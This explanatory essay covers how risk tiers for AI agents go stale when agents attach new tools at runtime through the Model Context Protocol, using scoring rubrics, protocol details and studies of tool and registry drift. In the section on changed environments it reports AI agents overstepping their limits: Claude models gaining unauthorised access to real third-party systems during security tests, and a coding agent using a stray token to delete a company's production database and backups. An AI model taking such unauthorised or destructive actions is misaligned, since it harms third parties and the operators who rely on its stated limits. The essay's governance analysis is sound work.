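# Assigning risk tiers to AI agents whose tools are discovered and connected at runtime

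## What is a risk tier, and how does an agent get new tools after approval?

A risk tier is a class, such as low, medium or high, that determines which safeguards an AI system must have. Companies and regulators use tiers, and some laws define them, to concentrate scrutiny on the systems that could do the most harm. An assessor works out what a system can do and how badly it could go wrong, then picks a tier. The organisation puts that tier's safeguards in place before anyone uses the system. This method relies on the system's abilities staying roughly as the assessor found them, but an AI agent's abilities often change because many agents can attach new tools while they run. The most widely used standard for attaching tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to outside software. In July 2026 its main software kits were getting close to half a billion downloads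 a month, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An *agent* is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools. Suppose a company uses one to check invoices. The agent reads an email from a supplier, looks up the matching order in the company's confidential ledger, and tells a clerk whether the two agree. A *tool* is a function the agent can call to read, compute or change something outside the model. The invoice agent has two, one that fetches emails and one that looks up ledger entries. The *host* is the application that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and can refuse them. In this example, it is the program on the clerk's screen. A *server* is a program that offers tools to agents over a protocol, such as the small program that connects to the ledger database and offers the lookup tool. A *credential* is a secret that another system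 accepts as proof of permission, such as an access token that lets the agent read the ledger but not write to it.

What an agent can do depends on its credentials as well as its tools. If the lookup tool has a token that also opens the payroll records, the same function can also retrieve salaries. The agent's *capability set* is everything it can do with its attached tools and the credentials it holds, and a tier is a judgement about that set.

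### How an assessor computes a tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) describes a scoring method for agents that organisations build in-house. The assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, then divides the total by the number of dimensions that apply to that type of agent. The table below lists the twelve dimensions in shortened wording, with the invoice agent's scores in the last column.

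| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, a person can step in | No oversight in real time | 2 |
| Decision scope | The task at hand | One business function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous loops without a person | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 1 |
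| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
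| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths, or paths through several tools | 1 |

The agent is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or if it sits at the top of a separate five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only watch. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low risk only if every dimension scores 1. A further checklist, covering matters such as personal data, financial transactions and links to external systems, affects which controls the framework recommends but not the tier.

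The most important rule is that a single score of 3 puts a system in the high tier. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach, and they adopted it so that averaging would not hide a serious hazard. Their example is a decision-support system that has a total of 17 and an average of only 1.42, but is in the high tier because it scores 3 for data sensitivity. It gets that score because some systems of this type handle regulated medical or financial data.

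Liu and colleagues use the average score to tell medium from low, but it never changes an agent's tier. An agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score above 1, and a single 2 already makes it at least medium, while a single 3 makes it high. Their knowledge assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from internal documents, has ten scores of 1 and two scores of 2, so its tier is medium even though its average is only 1.17.

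Liu and colleagues themselves raise the fair objection that this approach is too strict. Their example is ambient voice technology, software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features, and they credit it with large gains in clinical efficiency. They answer that no number of low scores should offset a high one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails. That seems right as a safety principle, but it puts many agents in the high tier. Their typical tool-using agent, which calls outside services through MCP, totals 25 and averages 2.08. It scores 3 for both system reach and data egress, and either score is enough to make it high risk.

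The invoice agent avoids that result because both of its tools stay inside the company. It scores 2 on six of the twelve dimensions. For autonomy, it acts on its own, but the clerk can step in. For temporal coupling, a misread email leads to a wrong lookup. It uses two internal systems, the mailbox and the ledger, and the ledger is confidential. A mistake would probably affect only the accounts department. The agent remembers what it has read for one session, meaning one continuous run on a task as the host tracks it. It scores 1 on the other six dimensions. It decides only about the current invoice, changes nothing that someone would have to undo, supervises no other agent, accumulates nothing between sessions, and sends its findings only to the clerk. The average is (6 × 2 + 6 × 1) / 12 = 18 / 12 = 1.5, so the tier is medium.

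Another assessor might dispute several of those numbers, and Liu and colleagues concede that scoring is subjective. Five of the six 2s could drop to 1 and the agent would still be medium risk. But if the assessor decided that the ledger is among the company's most valuable data, its score would rise from 2 to 3 and the agent would become high risk. Liu and colleagues' own profile of an agent that makes purchases and payments contains a similarly disputable score. The profile lists a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise, although the rubric assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Under the rubric as written, that agent would move from medium to high risk.

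The controls a company needs depend on the agent's risk tier. For low-risk agents, Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. For medium-risk agents, they recommend limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. For high-risk agents, they recommend third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and sometimes board approval. The invoice agent is medium-risk, so the company must be able to switch it off but doesn't need an outside reviewer to examine it.

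Liu and colleagues also tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, and acknowledge that a single assessment describes the agent only at one point in time. Someone therefore has to notice when the tools change, and how hard that is depends on how the tools are connected.

### How an agent finds tools through MCP

Under the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which servers it connects to, handles user consent and enforces security policy. It runs a separate connector, called a "client", for each server. A server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the inside of another server, so only the host has complete information about what the agent is connected to.

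The exchange itself is short, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets it out message by message:

1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the tools it currently offers. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. The specification's example is a tool named `get_weather`, which needs one piece of text, a city name or zip code. The ledger server might list a lookup tool that needs an order number.
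2. The host shows some or all of these definitions to the model by placing them in its context, the text from which the model works.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The host sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those arguments, the server runs the function, and the host passes the result back to the model.
4. If the server's tools change, the server can send the host a notice. The notice announces only that the list has changed, without naming the tools, so the host has to request the list again to find out what is new.

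Each call the model makes to the ledger goes through the host, so the host can refuse it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. A definition can also include tool annotations, which are labels from the server about how the tool behaves. The host must treat these as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

The list can differ from one request to the next for two reasons. First, the server's operator may change the tools, so if the operator of the ledger server adds a second tool on Tuesday, Tuesday's list includes it. Second, a server may return only the tools that the caller's permissions allow, so a token with wider permissions can bring back a longer list from the same server on the same day.

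Microsoft, in its advice on using the MCP server for its technical documentation, tells developers that the protocol treats the availability of tools as "dynamic, not fixed". It advises them to fetch the list of tools at runtime and let the model choose, rather than write tool names or expected behaviour into their programs. If a call fails with certain errors, they should assume their copy of the list is out of date, fetch a new one and try again. This is sensible engineering, since the program keeps working when the operator renames a tool. It also means a well-built host will accept a new tool without anyone at the company changing the agent.

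Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a host that works this way. According to Anthropic, when a server sends a change notice, Claude Code refreshes that server's tools automatically, without disconnecting. If a server finishes connecting while the model is working and tool search is on, as it is by default, Claude Code lists the server's tool names on the model's next request. Anthropic says the model can then find and call those tools before the user types anything further. A server that comes with a project's shared configuration file has to wait until the user approves it, and an organisation can block servers by policy. But the user is approving a server, which may add tools later. Rules that deny particular tools can still keep the model from using them, if someone has written those rules.

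### What the July 2026 revision changed

The MCP project released a new version of its specification on 28 July 2026, which it had announced as the largest revision since launch. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the differences from the November 2025 version, four of which affect how a host discovers its tools.

The first is the removal of sessions from the protocol. Previously, a host and a server opened with a handshake, and a session identifier could tie later requests together. Now every request stands alone and carries its own version number and list of supported features. The purpose was to let any copy of a server answer any request, so that operators can run many copies without shared storage. The protocol keeps no record of a whole task, so if a company wants to follow what an agent does throughout one, the host must keep that record. The revision also limits how a tool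 list can vary. A server may no longer show different lists to different connections, or reveal extra tools as a side effect of earlier requests on a connection. Lists may still change over time and differ between credentials.

The second is a new request, `server/discover`, which a host can send before doing anything else to get a server's supported versions, general capabilities and identity. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to support the request, but hosts may skip it and go straight to calling tools. The reply would also make a weak checkpoint, because it shows that a server offers tools without listing them, and the server supplies its own name and version, which the protocol doesn't verify. The specification advises hosts not to rely on the name or version for security decisions.

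Tool lists now come with a cache lifetime, the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat its copy as fresh. According to the proposal from Model Context Protocol, hosts previously had no way to tell a server whose list changed once a day from one whose list changed every second. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The lifetime is only a hint. A server may change its tools before it expires, and a host may keep using an expired copy if it fails to fetch a new one. Servers built with the official Python kit mark every list as stale immediately unless the developer chooses otherwise, but Model Context Protocol lets the host decide whether to honour the hint. Companies tend to renew approvals on a scale of months, far longer than the five minutes for which the list in the example is considered fresh.

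Finally, hosts must now opt into change notices by opening a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that lists the kinds of notice to send. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any other kind, so a host that leaves out tool changes receives no notices about them. The server's acknowledgement lists the kinds it has agreed to send, which may be fewer than the host requested. If the connection to a local server breaks, the subscription is lost and the host has to request it again. The specification also says only that servers "should" send a notice to subscribed hosts when their tools change. To catch every change, a host therefore also has to fetch the tool list itself and compare it with the last one.

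### Other routes to new tools

A host must know where to find a server before it can send a `tools/list` request, and registries supply the addresses. The official registry, which the MCP project opened in September 2025 and still labels a preview, holds each server's name, location and instructions for running it. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher must prove control of the web domain or GitHub account that appears in the server's name, so an entry is decent evidence of who published the server. It is poor evidence of what the server's tools do, because the registry leaves code scanning to the package sites that host the software and the marketplaces that reuse the registry's data. Users can report malicious entries after publication, and maintainers then remove them (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

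Registries do not let an agent search the web for tools entirely on its own. In March 2026, Serra (2026) noted in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, an Internet-Draft intended as information and not as a standard, that agents had no standard way to discover which web domains offer an MCP server, and proposed one. A host can still leave much of the choice of tools to the model. Model Context Protocol suggests that host developers keep a register of available servers, connect to one only when the model determines that it needs that server, and disconnect it when it is no longer relevant. The attached tools then depend on the task, and may differ between two runs of the same agent on the same morning.

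Tool search differs from connecting new tools at runtime because it only reveals tools that the host has already attached. It exists because tool definitions take up space in the model's context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that the definitions in a typical setup with five servers take up about 55,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, before the model has done any work. Models also get worse at choosing the right tool once they have more than 30 to 50 to choose from. With tool search, the host supplies up to 10,000 definitions and marks most of them as deferred. The model starts with a search function and a few common tools. When it needs another tool, it searches, and by default up to five matching definitions enter its context. Anthropic's kit for building agents has the feature on by default. A search doesn't change the capability set, which includes the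 deferred tools from the start, so an assessor who scored only the tools visible at first would miss most of the set.

An agent can also gain abilities through skills, which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of tasks that the agent loads when it needs them. The open format that Agent Skills describes also allows these folders to contain scripts. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* recommends skills as a way to give agents new abilities without changing their core instructions, so a reviewer who compares only those instructions before and after a skill is added will find no difference. A skill can also declare which MCP servers it needs, and the host may then connect them when the agent invokes the skill.

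An agent can also use another agent's tools by delegating. Agent-to-agent protocols let it pass a task to a second agent, which may belong to another company and have its own tools and credentials. This expands what the first agent can do without changing its list of tools. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any member, but whoever applies this rule has to know which agents are members and what tier each one has.

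The last route is code that the agent writes itself. In one arrangement that Model Context Protocol recommends to hosts, the model writes a short script that calls several tools in a row, and the script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. Each call still goes through the host, which holds the credentials and checks the call, because approving the script does not approve everything it does. Data can pass from one server to another without entering the model's context. Such a script combines existing tools in new sequences but does not create new tools. However, an agent with an unrestricted command line, network access and a credential within reach can write a program that logs in to an outside service and sends data there. That program is in effect a tool, but no server has listed it, so no `tools/list` request will return it.

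## Why can a tier assigned before deployment become wrong?

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent's email server adds a second tool that sends messages to any address. The agent's existing mailbox credential permits sending as well as reading. Once the host fetches the new tool list, the agent can email people outside the company. Nobody at the company has changed the agent, and its file still shows a medium tier.

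Scoring it again on the TrustX rubric of Liu and colleagues changes four of the twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | The agent creates messages, where before it only read |
| System reach | 2 | 3 | Messages arrive in other organisations' systems |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | Nobody can unsend an email that a supplier has read |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | Ledger data has a way out of the company |

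The total rises from 18 to 24 and the average from 1.5 to 2.0, and the three scores of 3 make the agent high risk. An assessor might lower reversibility to 2, arguing that a follow-up email partly repairs a mistaken one, but the other two 3s would keep the agent in the high tier. The company is still using medium-tier controls, so no outside reviewer has looked at an agent that can read the confidential ledger and email strangers.

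### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A tier summarises an agent's capability set.
2. The assessor fixed that set at the time of the assessment.
3. Discovering tools at runtime changes the set.
4. So the tier may no longer describe the agent.

A tier can go out of date even when an agent's tools and credentials stay the same, because it also covers properties that the tools don't determine. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, separates an agent's action space, which its tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it, and from its ability to pursue complex goals, which depends mostly on the model and its memory. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for tracing risk through agent systems, adds that an outside provider can replace the underlying model on its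 own schedule, so an agent that an institution validated yesterday may be running on a different model today.

The second premise is easier to dispute. Developers were giving agents command lines and browsers before MCP appeared in November 2024. A command line (or "shell") can run any program on a machine, and a browser can operate any website the agent can log in to. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser plus the user's login, or a code tool plus an access token. An assessor who searched the tool list for "Drive" would find only the first. Nobody could ever have listed everything agents like this can do, so discovery protocols don't seem to be the cause of the problem.

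I think the objection is right about those agents but doesn't apply to the others. A company can put an agent with an unrestricted shell in the high tier on the first day, and no tool added later will make that tier too low. The invoice agent had two narrow tools. An assessor could list everything they did, and the medium tier was reasonable until the agent connected to the email tool. When an agent like this can discover new tools, an assessor can't list in advance everything it might do, which was already true of agents with a shell.

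Narrow tools are also easier to govern while they remain in use. As Stein points out, a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser can download either a file the agent needs or malware. *RATION* (2026), which proposes access control based on measured risk, similarly acknowledges that a policy has less structure to work with when a tool accepts free-form commands.

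The third premise holds whenever the host attaches what it discovers. It follows only that the tier may become wrong, because many changes to the set of tools don't affect the tier. For example, if the ledger server added a tool that looked up orders by supplier name instead of order number, all twelve scores would stay the same. Servers also withdraw tools, which can leave a tier too high.

### Five kinds of change

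An agent's abilities can change in at least five ways, and a fresh tool list reveals only some of them.

| Change | Example with the invoice agent | What a fresh tool list shows |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The email server adds a sending tool | The new tool |
| A changed tool under an old name | The ledger lookup starts accepting the name of any database | The new definition, or nothing if only the code behind it changed |
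| Wider credentials | An administrator lets the ledger token write as well as read | Sometimes extra tools, often nothing |
| A different environment | A network change lets the agent's machine reach the internet | Nothing |
| A tool the agent writes | The agent gains a command line and writes a script that uploads files | The command line, but not the script |

Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer, changed its command tool between versions 0.1.34 and 0.1.35. The earlier version accepted a command and a time limit. The later one also let the agent choose which shell would interpret the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would consider the update compatible. But a company that had written its command rules for one shell could no longer be sure what those rules allowed.

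Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted 580 changes to input schemas that kept every old call valid, of which 412 also let the tool accept something new. Most of the 412 look minor, but a manual check of arguments found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with authority over what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. Such changes are concentrated in a few packages. An automatic check of argument names had flagged 84, and 62 of those came from two packages.

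Hosts mostly let these changes through. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products, including development kits, coding applications and a security scanner. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompts the user to approve a tool again when its schema widens. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, identifies a tool by its name, so an old approval carries over to the new version.

Comparing definitions wouldn't catch every change either. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published servers, holding the version numbers constant and repeating the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave responses that differed from the recorded ones, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. Pinning a version number therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way. A different response is only weak evidence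 that the tool's powers have changed, though, since a website behind the tool may simply have changed its content.

Credentials can widen an agent's reach without any change to its tools. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had issued the token for managing web domains, but the hosting provider gave every token of that type blanket permissions. An assessor who listed the agent's tools and the credentials issued to it would have missed this token, and one who found it might have assumed it worked only for domains.

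Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides the clearest case of a mistaken environment. It examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, which is standard for such tests but much more dangerous on the open internet. The testers had misjudged what the agents could reach, and no change to a tool list would have alerted them. One of the incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify the set of transcripts containing it until August.

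The misconfiguration was only part of the cause. Anthropic also concludes that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. Knowing which systems an agent can access isn't enough to predict how it will behave, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude model was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. But whoever judged the original tests acceptable was relying on isolation that wasn't in place, and Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

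### How often published tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count of changing tool definitions, tracing 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so fewer than half were unchanged. These figures probably overstate how often capabilities changed, because rewritten descriptions were among the most common changes in these packages, and a tool with a new description may work exactly as before.

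Studies of the official MCP registry seem to disagree. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the host can tell a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

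*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports much less change in the registry. Over 89 days ending in July 2026, about three-quarters of entries did not change, and only 11.9% changed within any 30 days. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes.

Most of the disagreement comes from the denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% represents 4,547 servers, but leaves servers with a single version out of the total. Those 4,547 servers make up 21% of the whole registry, close to the 19% that Bharti measured over 89 days, although the two studies define a change slightly differently. So perhaps a fifth of entries change within some months, and a small group changes constantly. Neither study observes the tools, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A company's exposure therefore depends a great deal on which servers it uses, and it can't determine that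 exposure from the registry.

### What newly attached tools can do

How much a new tool affects an agent's tier depends on what the tool does. Stein has the largest dataset on this, covering 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

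Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers to download counts from npm and PyPI, the main sources of JavaScript and Python packages. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

Developers are increasingly installing tools that can act, which raise an agent's action-authority score. When published tools are counted instead of downloads, only 36% act and about half just read.

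Stein acknowledges that downloads are a seriously limited measure of use. A download records an installation, not a call. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one reading tool and nine action tools adds mostly to the action share even if the agent only reads. The counts leave out private copies, cached installations, servers that agents reach over the network, and connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The study doesn't follow individual servers as they change. I trust the direction of the trend, but the 65% figure doesn't measure the share of agents' tool calls that change something.

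Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped make the servers, such as a code change credited to a coding agent or a configuration file for one. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. One sign was enough, so the figure includes servers where the help was trivial and misses those where nobody labelled it. The servers were also all published, and most were presumably made by developers who used a coding assistant. The figure is good evidence that agents can write tools easily, but poor evidence that they build their own tools in the middle of a task, which nobody seems to have measured. Stein notes that if agents do start building tools as they need them, those tools may never reach a public repository, and this way of monitoring them will stop being useful.

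### Can reassessment keep pace?

Liu and colleagues advise the obvious remedy, which is to reassess the agent whenever something changes. In *Risk Tiers*, which followed a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) also recommend classifying AI systems at defined points from before training until after release, and considering when to re-evaluate a released system that has gained capabilities. They are writing about frontier models, not agents that attach tools, and new models arrive far less often than new tools. Even so, they expect risk managers to struggle to discover a system's new capabilities before someone uses them for harm.

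Ameur and colleagues provide the best figures for estimating the workload. They designed a rule that requires fresh approval only when a schema change might let a tool do more, and tested it on their 39 packages. Over 21 months, it would have required 645 approvals for existing tools. Another 907 tools were new, and each of these also needs a decision. The total of 1,552 decisions averages about 1.9 per server per month (1,552 / (39 × 21)), so an agent with five servers would need nine or ten a month.

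The average obscures a large difference between third-party servers, which accounted for 605 of the 645 questions about existing tools, and the official reference servers, which accounted for only 40. Asking after every change to a tool's definition, including changes in wording, would have raised the 645 to 2,004. Nine or ten quick questions a month is manageable, although Ameur and colleagues worry that even 645 in 21 months would encourage people to approve without looking. Nine or ten full assessments a month, each with twelve scores to agree on, would take up a large part of somebody's job, and few companies would pay for that to supervise an invoice checker.

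Reassessment seems workable for a company that connects a few servers that rarely change, and Bharti's results suggest that many servers are like this. It seems much less workable for an agent whose host chooses servers to suit each task, because the set could change several times in a morning. Unless the host blocks each new tool until someone has scored it, the agent also runs under the old tier in the meantime.

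Reassessment also needs a trigger, and a faster assessor wouldn't provide one. Nothing in a tool list would have prompted PocketOS to look for a stray token, and Anthropic's testers had no reason to reassess an environment they believed was sealed.

### Assuming the worst

A company could avoid rescoring an agent whenever its tools change by scoring it on every tool it might ever attach. Liu and colleagues don't propose this, but we can use their results to work out the tiers it would produce. They scored a typical profile for each of seven kinds of agent. The last column below adds the tier each would get if it could attach any outside tool and therefore scored 3 for system reach and data egress, as their typical tool-using agent already does.

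| Type of agent | Average score | Tier | Worst-case tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | High | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | High | High |
| Physical agent, such as a robot | 1.92 | High | High |
| Decision support | 1.42 | High | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | Medium | High |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | Medium | High |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 1.17 | Medium | High |

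Four of the seven are in the high tier even without worst-case assumptions, and none is in the low tier. Worst-case scoring puts all seven in the same tier, so a chatbot that answers questions from internal documents is rated the same as an agent that runs business operations with nobody approving its actions. The company can then no longer use the tiers to decide where to send its few reviewers, which was the reason for having tiers.

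I find it hard to dispute that an agent with no restrictions at all on what it can attach is high risk. But the safeguards cost money, and the invoice agent would need third-party validation and perhaps board approval while it still had only two reading tools. Teams would also have less reason to choose their agents' tools carefully, because a careful team would get the same tier as one that connected everything it could find.

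Caputo and colleagues recommend a milder version, which is to add safety buffers that push borderline systems into a higher tier, with larger buffers for more uncertain measurements. This works when the uncertainty is small. But adding one email tool raised two of the invoice agent's scores from 1 to 3, the full range of the scale, so a buffer wide enough to cover the next unknown tool would leave no systems in the medium tier.

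The worst case is so bad because the agent may attach any tool. If the company's host allowed only tools that read the mailbox and the ledger, and the agent's credentials permitted nothing more, the agent's worst possible score would be about the same as its original one, and the medium tier would be informative again.

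## How can the risk of one unfamiliar tool be judged?

A host that attached only reading tools would keep the invoice agent in the medium tier, but someone has to decide which tools only read. When a new tool appears in a tool list, the assessor has little information beyond what the server's operator wrote. Suppose the new email tool is named `send_message`. Its description is "Sends an email from the connected mailbox", and its input schema has fields for a recipient, a subject and some text.

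The assessor can look at the operator's own labels, check whether a registry or publisher vouches for the server, have a program read the description and schema, analyse the code, or observe the tool running in a sandbox. Each method requires less trust in the operator than the one before it, but generally takes more effort. Outsiders cannot analyse code that the operator keeps private.

### The operator's own labels

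Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four annotations that give yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour. A March 2026 MCP post explains what they mean and what a host should assume when the operator leaves one out.

| Hint | Question | Default | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
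| Destructive | If it changes something, can it destroy as well as add? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Check its output for untrusted content if yes |

By default, a tool with no labels is treated as if it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Otherwise, an operator could get lenient treatment by leaving labels out. The project kept labels optional so that servers would stay easy to publish, so coverage is uneven.

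The share of tools without annotations varies by sample. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tool definitions from remote servers in July 2026 and found that 26% had no annotations. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which annotates everything and supplied 45% of the tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, looked at servers that users install on their own machines and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no annotations. Each server annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. A host can therefore expect about half of the tools it encounters, and perhaps more, to have no annotations.

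Nobody seems to have checked a broad sample of labels against what the tools do. The closest study, *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examined code from 1,000 repositories in the official registry for tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. About 5.4% of the destructive tools in the main sample were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when tools missed by the initial filter are included.

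Some of the mislabelling may come from different definitions of "destructive". Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because its effect is hard to undo. The Model Context Protocol advises developers to label operations non-destructive if they only add something. An email adds a message to somebody's inbox, so an honest developer could label `send_message` non-destructive and still have it counted as mislabelled.

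### What is an untrusted hint worth?

The maintainers argued about this before they adopted the annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it if they couldn't. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint, required hosts to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and left each host to decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for the Java kit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position, since it tells hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

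For setting a risk tier, Hosmer's position seems close to right. A host can safely believe an unfavourable label from an unknown operator, because an operator trying to hide a harmful tool has no reason to label it destructive. But an unfavourable label changes the assessment very little, because the defaults are already unfavourable. Only a favourable label would change it significantly, and a dishonest operator would give a harmful tool that label.

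The maintainers now distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong, whereas a contract enforces a result. If a proposed annotation is only valuable when it is true, they want it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime instead. Keeping an agent in a lower tier because a tool is labelled read-only is only sound if the label is true, so a company that wants to do this needs something firmer than the label, such as a credential that can't write.

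Few hosts act on the hints. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits and found that in 39 of them, labeling a tool as destructive did not affect whether a call went ahead.

The four hints also leave out much of what an assessor needs. A tool that fetches web pages and a tool that sends company data to strangers are both open-world, and no hint covers how sensitive the data is. In March 2026 five proposals to add annotations or related features were open. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an interest group in April, lists four for discussion, all of them drafts:

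- trust and sensitivity annotations, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote together
- a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces
- preflight checks, which would give a host information about a tool before it makes the call
- model preferences for tools

The trust and sensitivity draft would label call results as well as tools. According to the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the preflight proposal, those labels would mark data as sensitive or private and stay with it as the agent works. The interest group can only make recommendations, and the protocol's list of changes since the July 2026 revision contains no new hints. If the drafts pass, the new labels will still come from the same operators.

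### Registries and signatures

The official registry verifies who published a server, but Afsar notes that the metadata in its entries is self-declared. A company can get better evidence by keeping its own registry. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends giving agents only tools that have passed a documented security review, and recording a pinned version, a data classification and an expiry date for each review. It also warns about registries that exist only as documents, because agents keep finding and calling unreviewed tools unless the host or a gateway enforces the list.

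*Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, an article by the vendor Stacklok, proposes that a curated registry check tools' annotations against their source code, so that companies could treat the annotations as verified. This would make the annotations much more useful, but they would be only as reliable as the registry's method of checking the code.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol has no built-in way for a host to verify that a tool is unchanged since its approval. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes signed tool definitions, but it is one person's proposal and not a standard. A signature would show that the holder of a particular key issued the definition and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it would not show that the tool's description is true.

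### Version pinning and definition hashing

Companies can use version pinning to detect changes without waiting for signatures. A reviewer examines one exact release of a server package, and the company writes that release number into the host's configuration. The host then installs only that release until someone changes the number. If the email server were a pinned package, `send_message` would normally have appeared only after the company upgraded.

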